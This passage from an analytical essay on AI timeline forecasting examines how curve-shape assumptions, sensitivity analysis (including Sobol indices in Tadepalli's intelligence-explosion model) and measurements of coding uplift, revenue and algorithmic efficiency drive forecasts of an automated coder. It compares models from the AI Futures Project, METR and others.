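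There may also be a limit to how far anyone can measure the curve. Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that horizons will stop being very meaningful beyond about one month at 80% success, and he didn't expect good benchmarks for tasks that long. He still thought slightly superexponential growth plausible over the following two years. If he is right about the limit, no one could check the last 7 or so of the 16 doublings to Lifland's target.

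### What the corrections changed

Lifland's original median for the time-horizon model was August 2027. The May 2025 revision moved it to February 2029. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, added 13 months. Fixing the bug in the research speedup, which titotal's critique had revealed, added another 9 months and moved the median to November 2029. By then, the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55% to about 30%.

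These corrections mostly concerned AI's effect on research, but Lifland also changed when the superexponential curve applies. In the original model, each run was superexponential either from the start or never. In the revised model, 25% of runs start that way and most of the others switch at some longer horizon, so about 90% eventually become superexponential. This change moved the median 5 months later.

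titotal found the new version even harder to justify. If growth is still exponential today and bends later, the recent speedup can't be evidence for the bend. Only the conceptual arguments remain. That is correct, although Lifland and his co-authors were by then relying mainly on those arguments anyway. They wrote in late 2025 that they should have given superexponential growth more than 45% from the beginning.

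Lifland also placed much more weight on the other *AI 2027* model, where growth in the time horizon is only one of several steps. The curve matters less in that model, and the new switching rule moved its median one month earlier. But the critique of the curve still applies to the time-horizon step.

### The same guess in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both earlier models and kept the superexponential curve by default. It relates the time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, so progress can slow if investment does. One parameter is the ratio of the effective compute needed for each doubling of the horizon to that needed for the previous doubling. If the ratio is 1, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute, and if it is below 1, the growth is superexponential. The parameter now had a distribution, and Lifland's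 median was 0.92, close to the 0.9 implied by the old 10% rule.

In the AXRP interview, Lifland put about 90% on superexponential growth, compared with the original 45%. That 90% covers a wide range of curves, including one with a parameter value of 0.99, where each doubling is only 1% easier than the last. With the *AI 2027* inputs, that curve takes 68 months to reach a ten-year horizon, compared with 73 for an exponential and 37 under the 10% rule. Knowing that a forecaster expects superexponential growth therefore reveals little about the date without the value of this parameter.

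Kwa found that changing this parameter could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In the research note that METR published, Kwa suspected that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter accurately. A reader who set it to exactly 1 on the model's website got 2042. Lifland said in the interview that the method's two big limitations were that the shape of the curve was very hard to set and that people disagreed wildly about how capable an AI must be to automate coding.

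Structural assumptions also account for most of the difference between the *AI 2027* models and the AI Futures Project's new model, which forecasts full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than they did. The AI Futures Project attributed the shift mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and said that its modelling improvements had changed its views more than the new empirical evidence had.

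### Reducing the dependence on shape

Forecasters can avoid treating a single curve as certain by assigning weights to several, as Lifland and Jurkovic did, but the weights are guesses too. The table shows how the weights affect the time needed to reach a ten-year horizon. The calculations use a lognormal doubling time with a median of 4.5 months and a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.5, keep the weight on subexponential growth at 10%, and again leave out steps 4 and 5.

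| Weight on superexponential growth | Weight on exponential growth | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 78 months |
| 45% | 45% | 57 months |
| 90% | 0% | 40 months |

With equal weights, the median is 57 months, between 37 for the superexponential curve and 73 for the exponential one. Someone who believed in either curve would think 57 months was the wrong central estimate. A forecast that combines curves is therefore more informative if it also gives the result for each curve.

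Another remedy is a simpler model. titotal thought METR was right to fit only an exponential to so few points, since even three adjustable parameters could produce very different forecasts. Lifland and his co-authors agreed that simplicity is valuable, but argued that with a simpler model they would have to account for the missing factors by intuition, which would be less transparent. Fitting an exponential also assumes a shape for the curve, because it sets α to exactly zero.

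Kwa's 8-parameter model leaves out the time horizon, but its logistic automation curve is also a choice. Kwa picked the logistic because it is the simplest function that stays between 0 and 1. Its steepness is a guess, and the guessed range means effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%. At the model's initial growth rate of 13-fold a year, this takes between 7 and 20 months, so the guess changes the date by only about a year over that stretch.

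The model also contains a formula that can become infinite. Research output is the product of labour and computing power, each raised to an exponent, so unlimited computing power would give unlimited progress even with fixed labour. Lifland considered this implausible, and the AI Futures Model avoids it. Kwa was less sure, and replied that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over the relevant period, so the choice of formula hardly affects the results. This is a good defence because the forecast stays far from the infinity. The *AI 2027* curve can't be defended this way when the target is ten years.

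The third remedy is to extrapolate a quantity that needs fewer doublings to reach the milestone. The AI Futures Project wrote in August 2026 that uncertainty about superexponential growth could lead to "vastly different predictions", and this was one reason it turned to revenue and coding uplift, the gain from AI coding help. With Kokotajlo's inputs, coding uplift is only 4.25 doublings from the milestone. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the wait would fall from 21 months to 18. The same change would shorten the wait for a ten-year time horizon by 36 months.

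## Finding which guesses decide the result

A forecaster rarely has time to investigate every parameter, so it helps to know which ones matter most. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. Even a large error in some guesses would barely change the forecast, while other guesses can move it by years.

### Changing one guess at a time

The simplest method is to change one input, keep the others at their central values, and see how far the result moves. This takes a few minutes with the three-parameter model of coding uplift, in which the wait for an automated coder is

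*t* = *d* × log₂[(*A* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, give a wait of 21 months. The table replaces one median at a time with an alternative, in some cases taken from the evidence he weighed.

| Input | Kokotajlo's median | Faster alternative | Slower alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the gain (*d*) | 5 months | 3.5 months: wait of 15 months | 8 months: wait of 34 months |
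| Present uplift (*u*) | 2 | 4: wait of 13 months | 1.2: wait of 33 months |
| Uplift at the automated coder (*A*) | 20 | 10: wait of 16 months | 32: wait of 25 months |

The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a doubling time that is 60% longer makes the wait 60% longer. The threshold matters less because the wait depends on it logarithmically. Doubling *A* − 1 adds one doubling time, or 5 months, to the wait, however high the threshold already is. Even a threshold of 100 would give a wait of 33 months.

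The present uplift is inside the same logarithm as the threshold, but it matters about twice as much here. Raising the uplift from 1.2 to 4 multiplies the gain (uplift minus 1) by 15, whereas raising the threshold from 10 to 32 multiplies the gain at the milestone by only 3.4. Small errors in the uplift therefore have large effects when it is close to 1. The METR study that Kokotajlo considered put uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and the two ends of that range give waits of 44 and 33 months.

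Changing one input at a time doesn't show how the effect of each input depends on the others. Raising the threshold from 10 to 32 adds 9 months to the wait if the gain doubles every 5 months, but 14 months if it doubles every 8. Using all three slower alternatives together gives a wait of 58 months, although adding up their separate delays would give only 49.

### Dividing up the uncertainty

Variance-based sensitivity analysis lets all the inputs vary together, then works out how much of the spread in the results comes from each. It measures spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The first-order Sobol index of an input, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the share of the variance that a forecaster would expect to remove by learning that input exactly:

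*S*ᵢ = 1 − E(Var[*Y* | *x*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

Here *Y* is the model's output and Var(*Y*) is its variance over all runs. Var[*Y* | *x*ᵢ] is the variance that remains once the forecaster knows the input *x*ᵢ, and E averages this over the values *x*ᵢ might have.

Suppose the faster and slower alternatives in the table are equally likely and independent. Their eight combinations give waits from 5.5 to 58 months, with a variance of 275. Fixing the present uplift at 1.2 leaves four waits with a variance of 237, and fixing it at 4 leaves four with a variance of 61. These two variances average 149, so the index for the present uplift is 1 − 149/275, or 46%. The same calculation gives 36% for the doubling time and 10% for the threshold.

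These indices add up to 92% of the variance. The other 8% comes from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. A forecaster can remove that 8% only by learning the values of more than one input.

An important input can have an index of zero if it affects the result only through interactions with other inputs. Suppose a result depends on whether two fair coins land the same way up. Learning how one coin landed leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so each coin has an index of zero, even though the two coins together settle the result. So when the indices add up to much less than 100%, a low index is weak evidence that an input doesn't matter. It then helps to calculate an index for a group of inputs learned together.

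### Tadepalli's model of an intelligence explosion

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Sobol indices to find which uncertainties matter most for a software-driven intelligence explosion. Such an explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that needs no additional computing power or human researchers.

In this model, AI progress speeds up AI research by improving capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other.

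If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do hold research back. With *L* human researchers and a share *a* of tasks automated, research capacity can't exceed

*L* / (1 − *a*)^(1/(1 − σ))

however much work AI does on the rest. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others. If σ is 0, it doesn't make up for it at all, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, so automating half the tasks can at most double research capacity. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, automating half the tasks can raise it almost sixfold.

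If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow because the same computing power has to be shared among them.

Research also gets harder as researchers use up the easiest improvements. To keep accelerating, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to yield more than one doubling of efficiency, and more than one doubling of the limit in the formula above. Tadepalli calls the number of doublings the returns and estimates them from growth rates:

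efficiency returns = *g*ᵥ / *g*ᵣ

capability returns = *k* × *s* × *g*ₕ / [(1 − σ) × *g*ᵣ]

An explosion occurs in the model only if both are above 1. The six inputs are as follows.

| Input | Central value | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency on a fixed set of tasks (*g*ᵥ) | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Lognormal |
| Growth in research labour (*g*ᵣ) | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Log-uniform |
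| Growth in the 50% time horizon (*g*ₕ) | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | Lognormal |
| Share of horizon growth that comes from software (*s*) | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Uniform |
| How quickly work thins out at longer task lengths (*k*) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Log-uniform |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Uniform |

The growth rates are natural logarithms of yearly multiples, so 0.92 means that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year.

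The inputs differ a lot in quality. The parameter *k* converts growth in the time horizon into automation. If *k* is 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI couldn't yet do, and if it is 0.52, about 30%. Tadepalli got 1.31 by fitting a curve to the 15 METR tasks with measured human times above four hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead gave 0.52. Nobody has an estimate of σ that applies directly to this model, so Tadepalli borrowed 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of AI automation.

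The central values give efficiency returns of 1.07 and capability returns of 3.45, so both conditions hold, though the first holds only narrowly. Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 7% |

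The median of capability returns across the draws was 2.01, well below the 3.45 from the central values, mostly because the ranges for *k* and σ extend further below their central values than above them. Two forecasters with the same evidence could therefore report quite different estimates if one used the central values and the other used the median of the draws.

The 49% is the share of draws that produced an intelligence explosion, using distributions chosen to span the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy, and too focused on past AI development, to support a precise probability. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could prevent an explosion, and AI with better research judgement than any human, which could cause one.

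The Sobol indices are the more useful result. The output is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, so the indices measure uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

| Input learned | Share of the uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 45% |
| Growth in research labour | 11% |
| *k* | 2% |
| σ | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 1% |
| Growth in the time horizon | 0% |
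| All five inputs other than growth in efficiency, together | 24% |

Efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty on its own and another 31% through its interactions with the other five inputs. Someone who knew those five inputs exactly would therefore still face 76% of the uncertainty.

The figures for *k* and σ are low, even though both inputs have wide ranges and σ is close to a pure guess, because the capability condition holds in 85% of draws and changing either input seldom changes the answer. The efficiency returns are close to 1, so a moderate change in efficiency growth often changes the answer. This ranking applies only to whether an explosion occurs. *k* and σ would matter far more for the size of the capability returns, and efficiency growth wouldn't matter at all, because it isn't in the formula for those returns.

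### What it is worth to learn a parameter

The value of information is how much learning something before making a decision is likely to improve the outcome. Tadepalli concludes that better data on efficiency growth have the highest value of information for judging whether an explosion is plausible. A Sobol index is a good guide to this value, but it measures only uncertainty, and the value also depends on the available choices and their costs.

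In Tadepalli's simulation, an explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these shares are probabilities and that a government can spend $3 billion on preparations that would prevent $10 billion of damage if an explosion occurred. With a 49% chance of an explosion, the preparations prevent $4.9 billion of damage on average, so they are worth buying. If the government first learned that efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth, it would cancel the preparations and save $3 billion. There is a one in five chance of that, so the information is worth at least $600 million.

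Now suppose the preparations cost $9 billion. The government wouldn't buy them at 49%, or even if it learned that efficiency growth was in the fastest fifth, where they would prevent $8.5 billion of damage on average. Learning which fifth efficiency growth is in would remove as much uncertainty as before, but it would be worth nothing because the government would do the same thing whatever it learned.

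If an input's index is exactly zero, learning that input alone never changes the probability of an explosion, so it has no value for a decision that depends only on whether one occurs. In Tadepalli's model, the index for growth in the time horizon is close to zero, even though this growth is one of the most closely watched trends in AI. It would matter much more in a forecast that extrapolates the horizon to a milestone.

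### Eight parameters or thirty-three

Reducing the number of parameters makes it easier to see which ones matter. The 8-parameter model that Kwa built and METR published has two main equations. One gives the speed at which software efficiency, *S*, improves:

d*S*/d*t* = [*L*/(1 − *f*)]^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*L* is human labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. As *f* rises, people concentrate on fewer tasks and research speeds up. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The other equation is the logistic automation curve, whose steepness is *v*.

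The model's median date for automating 99% of AI research is late 2032. To see which parameters mattered, Kwa set each one to a series of values, drew the others from their distributions, and plotted the median date. This is better than holding the others at their central values, because it averages over many combinations.

β and *v* mattered most. Even a β of 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range of 0.3 to 1, moves the median only to 2034. *v* sets the steepness of the automation curve, and so how much more effective compute it takes to get from 50% to 99% automation. That increase is about 1,000-fold at the steep end of Kwa's range and about 240-million-fold at the shallow end. At the model's initial growth rate of 13-fold a year, the first would take 2.7 years and the second 7.5 years. The relative importance of labour and computing power in research had little effect on the date, because both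 grow quickly in the model.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives similar dates for a somewhat easier milestone, the automated coder. The median is late 2030 with Lifland's parameters and 2029 with Kokotajlo's.

| | Kwa's model | AI Futures Model (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 | 33 |
| Most influential inputs for the date | Rising difficulty of research (β) and steepness of the automation curve (*v*) | Present doubling time of the time horizon, change in successive doublings, and horizon needed for an automated coder |
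| Choosing good experiments | Part of research in general | A separate skill, with several parameters of its own |
| Relationships between inputs | Mostly independent | Some correlated |

The simpler model does not use the time horizon, so it omits the growth-shape parameter that can move the AI Futures Model's date by two decades. It was also quick to build and is fairly easy to check. Kwa took the two models' similar dates as a sign that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification, though the models share some guesses.

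The main drawback is that Kwa's model can't predict much about what happens after AI takes over research. In the AI Futures Model, AI that is better than people at choosing experiments can speed up progress enormously at that stage. That model also assumes that AI which improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at choosing experiments, so everything goes fast in more of its simulations.

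Leaving a parameter out of a model doesn't remove the uncertainty about it. Kwa wrote that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In comments on METR's note on the forum LessWrong, one of the AI Futures Model's developers called the simpler model implausibly confident that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa agreed that a considered forecast should be more uncertain than the model. The simpler model is useful for seeing how the main inputs affect the median date, but its range of dates seems too narrow to use as a forecast.

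### The limits of the tested range

A sensitivity analysis covers only the inputs that someone chose to vary. Kwa set the future growth of computing power and human labour as fixed schedules, so the analysis couldn't show how much they mattered. Another commenter tested this indirectly by setting β to a trillion, which stops software from improving. The model still reached 99% automation by 2045, so the assumed growth in computing power and the shape of the automation curve were enough to produce that result. Kwa agreed that the curve's shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

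The same thing can happen in a much smaller calculation. METR (2026) estimated how much AI speeds up researchers from how much more code they produce. If they produce 8 times as much code, spend half their time coding, and get no help with anything else, the simplest formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* reports that this figure hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. With a lower elasticity, AI must have sped up coding more than 8-fold to produce that much code, but each further speedup is worth less, and the two effects almost cancel. A modeller therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of the elasticity, at least when the code multiple is close to 8. The uplift depends much more on the share of time spent coding. A share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and a share of 70% would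 give 4.3.

Varying parameters also can't reveal a mistake in the equations. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down a five-year difference between the dates that the new model and the *AI 2027* time-horizon model produce with median parameters. About one year came from new parameter estimates and another from assuming slower growth in computing power and staff. The other three came from changes to how the model represents research, such as including diminishing returns and the computing power that experiments need. Testing the old model's parameters one by one would not have revealed that three-year difference.

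Even when a forecaster varies an input, the result depends on the range chosen, which is often a guess. When the threshold ranges from 10 to 32, the wait in the coding-uplift model varies by 9 months. When it ranges from 10 to 1,000, the wait varies by 34 months, and the threshold affects the wait more than either of the other inputs does over its range in the first table.

Published estimates don't fully solve this problem. Tadepalli based the distribution for efficiency growth on four of them, one of which was only 0.09 a year. Averaging it with three much higher estimates gave a distribution that almost never produces a value that low. If 0.09 were correct, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1 and an explosion would be impossible in the model. Tadepalli had reasons to give that estimate little weight, since it covers only part of efficiency progress. But the 45% index measures uncertainty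 within the pooled distribution, which is narrower than the disagreement between the sources.

One way to test a range is to rerun the model with a different one. Epoch AI reran the Monte Carlo simulation of Davidson's takeoff model with a more aggressive distribution for the computing power needed to automate all tasks. It also ranked the parameters by importance, though it called the ranking superficial.

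*AI 2027* tested one guess over too narrow a range. Lifland and Jurkovic's fitted curve for RE-Bench scores had to reach 1.5, and they assumed a ceiling of 2.0. When they tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, the date barely changed, and they reported that the ceiling didn't matter much.

titotal pointed out that every ceiling in this range is well above the target. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5 at all. The date is insensitive to the ceiling only while the ceiling stays comfortably above the target, and the wait grows without limit as the ceiling falls towards it. The error did not directly affect the final forecast, which did not use the fitted curve. Lifland and Jurkovic may also have had good reason to think a ceiling of 1.4 unlikely, since it would mean that AI never matches the best human on these tasks. But unlikely is not the same as impossible. A forecaster who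 gave it a 10% chance would need a simulation in which 10% of runs never reach the target.

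## Replacing a guess with a measurement

Once a forecaster knows which guesses matter most, the next step is to replace them with measurements. Some quantities are hard to measure directly. For example, nobody can observe the share of AI research tasks that AI could do, because nobody has a complete list of the tasks. A forecaster can sometimes rewrite the model to use an observable quantity instead. This requires an assumption about how the two quantities are related, which is still a guess, but often one that is easier to check.

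### Rewriting a model around observable quantities

Tadepalli's model of an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the automated share of research grows. Anthropic has taken a step towards measuring this share. Tadepalli reports that the company's researchers sorted its model development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only totals, so outsiders can't use the list or check the ratings.

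Tadepalli therefore worked out the automated share from the time horizon:

1. Rank research tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them.
2. Assume that an AI with a time horizon of *h* can do every task up to that length and none beyond it.
3. Weight tasks by the hours they take, so the automated share is the share of all working hours that goes into tasks no longer than *h*.
4. Assume that beyond some length *h*₀, the share of hours in longer tasks falls as a power of the length. Statisticians call this a Pareto tail.

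The share of work left to people is then

*F*₀ × (*h*/*h*₀)^(−*k*)

where *F*₀ is the share of hours in tasks longer than *h*₀. Among the METR tasks with measured human times, 74% of the hours are in tasks longer than four hours. With Tadepalli's central value of 1.31 for *k*, the formula predicts 30% for tasks longer than eight hours, and the actual figure is 37%. That is a fair fit, but none of the measured times exceeds 18.5 hours, and much research takes weeks or months. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context, so they may be a poor guide to how research hours divide up.

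The model also contains a "level of technology", *A*, which has no units. It grows at the rate

*g*ₐ = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *R* is research effort, δ is a constant, λ allows for duplicated work and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If this growth rate stays constant, the rise in *R*^λ must exactly offset the fall in *A*^(−β), so λ*g*ᵣ = β*g*ₐ, where *g*ᵣ is the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency grows at η*g*ₐ, where η is another unknown constant. The model's efficiency returns, λη/β, therefore equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by *g*ᵣ. The unobservable level has dropped out, and so has the need to estimate λ, β and η separately.

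The drawback of this method is that it assumes steady growth over a common period. Tadepalli's figure for research labour mostly covers the time since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025 and the others go back to 2012. Tadepalli acknowledges the mismatch.

### Time horizon, uplift or revenue

The AI Futures Project's model originally used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. Because that method relied heavily on guesses about the required horizon and the shape of the curve, Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives in August 2026.

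Their preferred measure is uplift. They think the uplift level that corresponds to an automated coder is much less uncertain than the corresponding time horizon, and that the shape of the curve matters less.

Revenue has the advantage of reflecting what customers find useful enough to pay for. In April, the AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times 12) had continued to grow tenfold a year into the range of $10 billion. At that rate, revenue doubles every 3.6 months. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and the number of customers, so it can rise without any change in what AI can do.

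| Quantity | What people can observe | What the forecaster still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Success on tasks of known length | The horizon an automated coder needs, and the shape of the curve over many doublings |
| Coding uplift | How much faster programmers work with AI | The uplift at the milestone, and that speeding up programmers eventually leads to replacing them |
| Revenue | What customers pay | The revenue that corresponds to automated coding, and that sales keep pace with ability |

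The three methods gave quite similar dates for the automated coder, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging sign. But the same forecasters set the parameters for all three methods and then chose how much weight each got, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had applied each method.

### Measuring coding uplift

An experimenter can try to measure uplift by timing people with and without AI. METR (2026) attempted this with 57 experienced open-source developers, starting in August 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, and the developers recorded how long the tasks took. The table shows METR's results converted into uplift, with its earlier study for comparison.

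| Developers | Change in time with AI | Uplift | Confidence interval for uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 study | 19% longer | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Later study, returning developers | 18% shorter | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Later study, new developers | 4% shorter | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

These are the figures of 1.04 and 1.2 that Kokotajlo used. Both intervals from the later study include no speedup at all.

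METR traced the likely downward bias to who took part and which tasks they chose. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

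Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to 9 hours each and the other two to 1 hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74 and the true uplift is 1.35. If the developer keeps the two tasks where AI helps most out of the study, the total falls from 80 hours to 72 and the measured uplift is 1.11.

Timing was also a problem, because developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably getting more help than in early 2025, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

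The April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, which gave the figure of 4, avoided some of these problems. It covered employees of a leading AI company, the group the forecast is about, and nobody had to give up AI to take part. But respondents had to imagine how fast they would have worked without AI, and METR warns that such self-reports can be quite unreliable. Lifland and colleagues also think Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift.

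AI also changes which tasks people attempt. Suppose that in a 40-hour week, an engineer uses AI to finish an important task that would take 40 hours by hand, plus minor tasks that would take 120 hours by hand and that nobody would otherwise have done. The engineer can truthfully report an uplift of 4, even though the company has gained little beyond the important task. METR's experiment has a related problem, because the time saved on a task is a poor measure of the task's value.

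An earlier Anthropic survey gave a much lower figure. In late 2025, according to O'Reilly, 132 of the company's engineers reported a 50% productivity boost, or an uplift of 1.5. AI tools improved between the two surveys, but respondents may interpret "productivity" differently from "speedup", so we can't attribute the whole difference to better tools.

Greenblatt's 1.7 covers all AI research labour, so the figure for coding alone should be higher, by an amount that depends on how much AI helps with the rest of the work. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI helps with nothing else, the formula METR used for code output gives 2.9 for coding. If AI also makes the other half 1.45 times as fast, the coding figure is only 2.

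| Estimate | Population | Method | Uplift | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Open-source developers, late 2025 | Random assignment of tasks | 1.04 to 1.2 | Too low |
| Anthropic survey | Anthropic staff, April 2026 | Self-report | 4 | Too high |
| Greenblatt | AI research labour | Private judgement | 1.7 | Too low for coding alone |

Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound but gave no formula for reaching 2, which happens to be the geometric mean of 1.2, 1.7 and 4. His forecast, however, extrapolates uplift minus one, and the geometric mean of that quantity gives an uplift of 1.75, or 1.44 if METR's lower figure replaces the higher one. With his other inputs, these values would delay the automated coder by about 2 and 6 months, respectively.

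The estimates also date from different months. If the gain doubles every 5 months, as Kokotajlo assumed, an uplift of 4 in April would be 6.2 by August, and METR's 1.2, taken as a figure for November 2025, would be 1.7 by August. The choice of 2 is defensible, but these measurements would also support 1.5 or 3.

### OpenAI's figures on research automation

AI companies can observe their own researchers at work, which gives them data that outsiders lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the use of AI agents at the company in September, and OpenAI published more figures in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help.

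| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve fitted to OpenAI's October figures gives a 50% time horizon of about two hours, while METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figures cover real research tasks and use its own estimates of how long humans would take. But the gap suggests that a horizon from a test suite may greatly overstate what AI can finish unaided in a company.

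The growth rates are closer. Converted using the slopes of the March and October curves, the improvement is 1.5 to 2.8 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one doubling every 2.5 to 4.6 months. METR's trend since 2023, one doubling every 4.3 months, falls within that range. A forecaster might therefore trust METR's data more for the speed of progress than for the present level of capability.

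OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from 5% to 43%, overall success rises from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. If researchers instead came to trust agents with harder tasks, the agents improved more than the figures show.

Success also varied by type of work. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. This counts against Tadepalli's assumption that a task's length alone determines whether AI can do it, although the two kinds of work may also differ in length.

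Other figures measure how much researchers use agents. The median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the recent trend. Using this doubling time for uplift would put the automated coder only about four months away. But spending is an input to research, and researchers can double their use of agents without doubling what they gain. Some of the increase in spending also came from a shift to more expensive models.

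A survey question in the November report comes closer to measuring uplift. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. If the remaining 60% with agents could do at least as much as the full team without them, the uplift in research labour is at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7, the same as Greenblatt's estimate. The question also resembles the definition of an automated coder, which a company would choose over all of its programmers. Asking it every few months would show how close researchers think they are to having one. The trade is hypothetical, though, so respondents had little reason to consider it carefully.

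Anthropic's index of its own research work measures automation more directly. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so people still spent time on that 26%. If they had spent none, Amdahl's law would give an uplift of 1.35. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the index, and bias in those ratings could affect the trend.

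### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers have used both prices and training runs to estimate growth in efficiency, the input that mattered most in Tadepalli's sensitivity analysis.

In the price method, researchers pick a fixed score on a benchmark, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They track how the price of reaching that score falls as new models appear, then remove the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware. They use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep prices fairly close to costs. Hardware improved about 1.3-fold a year, which left a 3.2-fold annual gain from better algorithms, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

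Raw prices fell much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the benchmark and score. Part of this decline came from hardware and pricing decisions. Companies can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, for example by training a small model on a larger one's answers. This can cut the computing power needed to run a model to a tenth, but training then takes 10 to 100 times as much. A forecaster who treated the whole fall in price as a gain in efficiency would be ignoring the extra training.

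The other method compares training runs. Researchers record how much computing power went into training many models and estimate how much a newer model needs to match an older one. The requirement halved every 8.4 months for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and every 9 months for image recognition. These studies measure computing power directly and cover about a decade, but they estimate the efficiency of training AI, while Tadepalli's model needs the efficiency of running it.

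The lowest estimate comes from retraining old designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, meaning that they might save little in a small model but a great deal in a large one. Dividing 6,930 by 2,700 leaves a gain of only 2.6-fold from the other changes over eleven years.

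| Source of the estimate | Gain per year | Growth rate | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of open-weight models | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training of language models | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training of image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Retrained designs, without gains that depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The last column divides each growth rate by Tadepalli's central figure for growth in research labour, and an explosion requires a result above 1. The estimates differ by about a factor of ten, mostly because they count different things. Including the gains that depend on scale would raise the lowest growth rate from 0.09 to 0.80, close to the others.

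The right definition depends on the question. A software-driven intelligence explosion takes place with a fixed amount of computing power, so any past gain that came from applying the same ideas at larger scales would not continue. This is a reason to take the low estimate of 0.09 seriously. But researchers could still find new ideas that work well at their existing scale, and the low estimate leaves out much of the benefit of such ideas.

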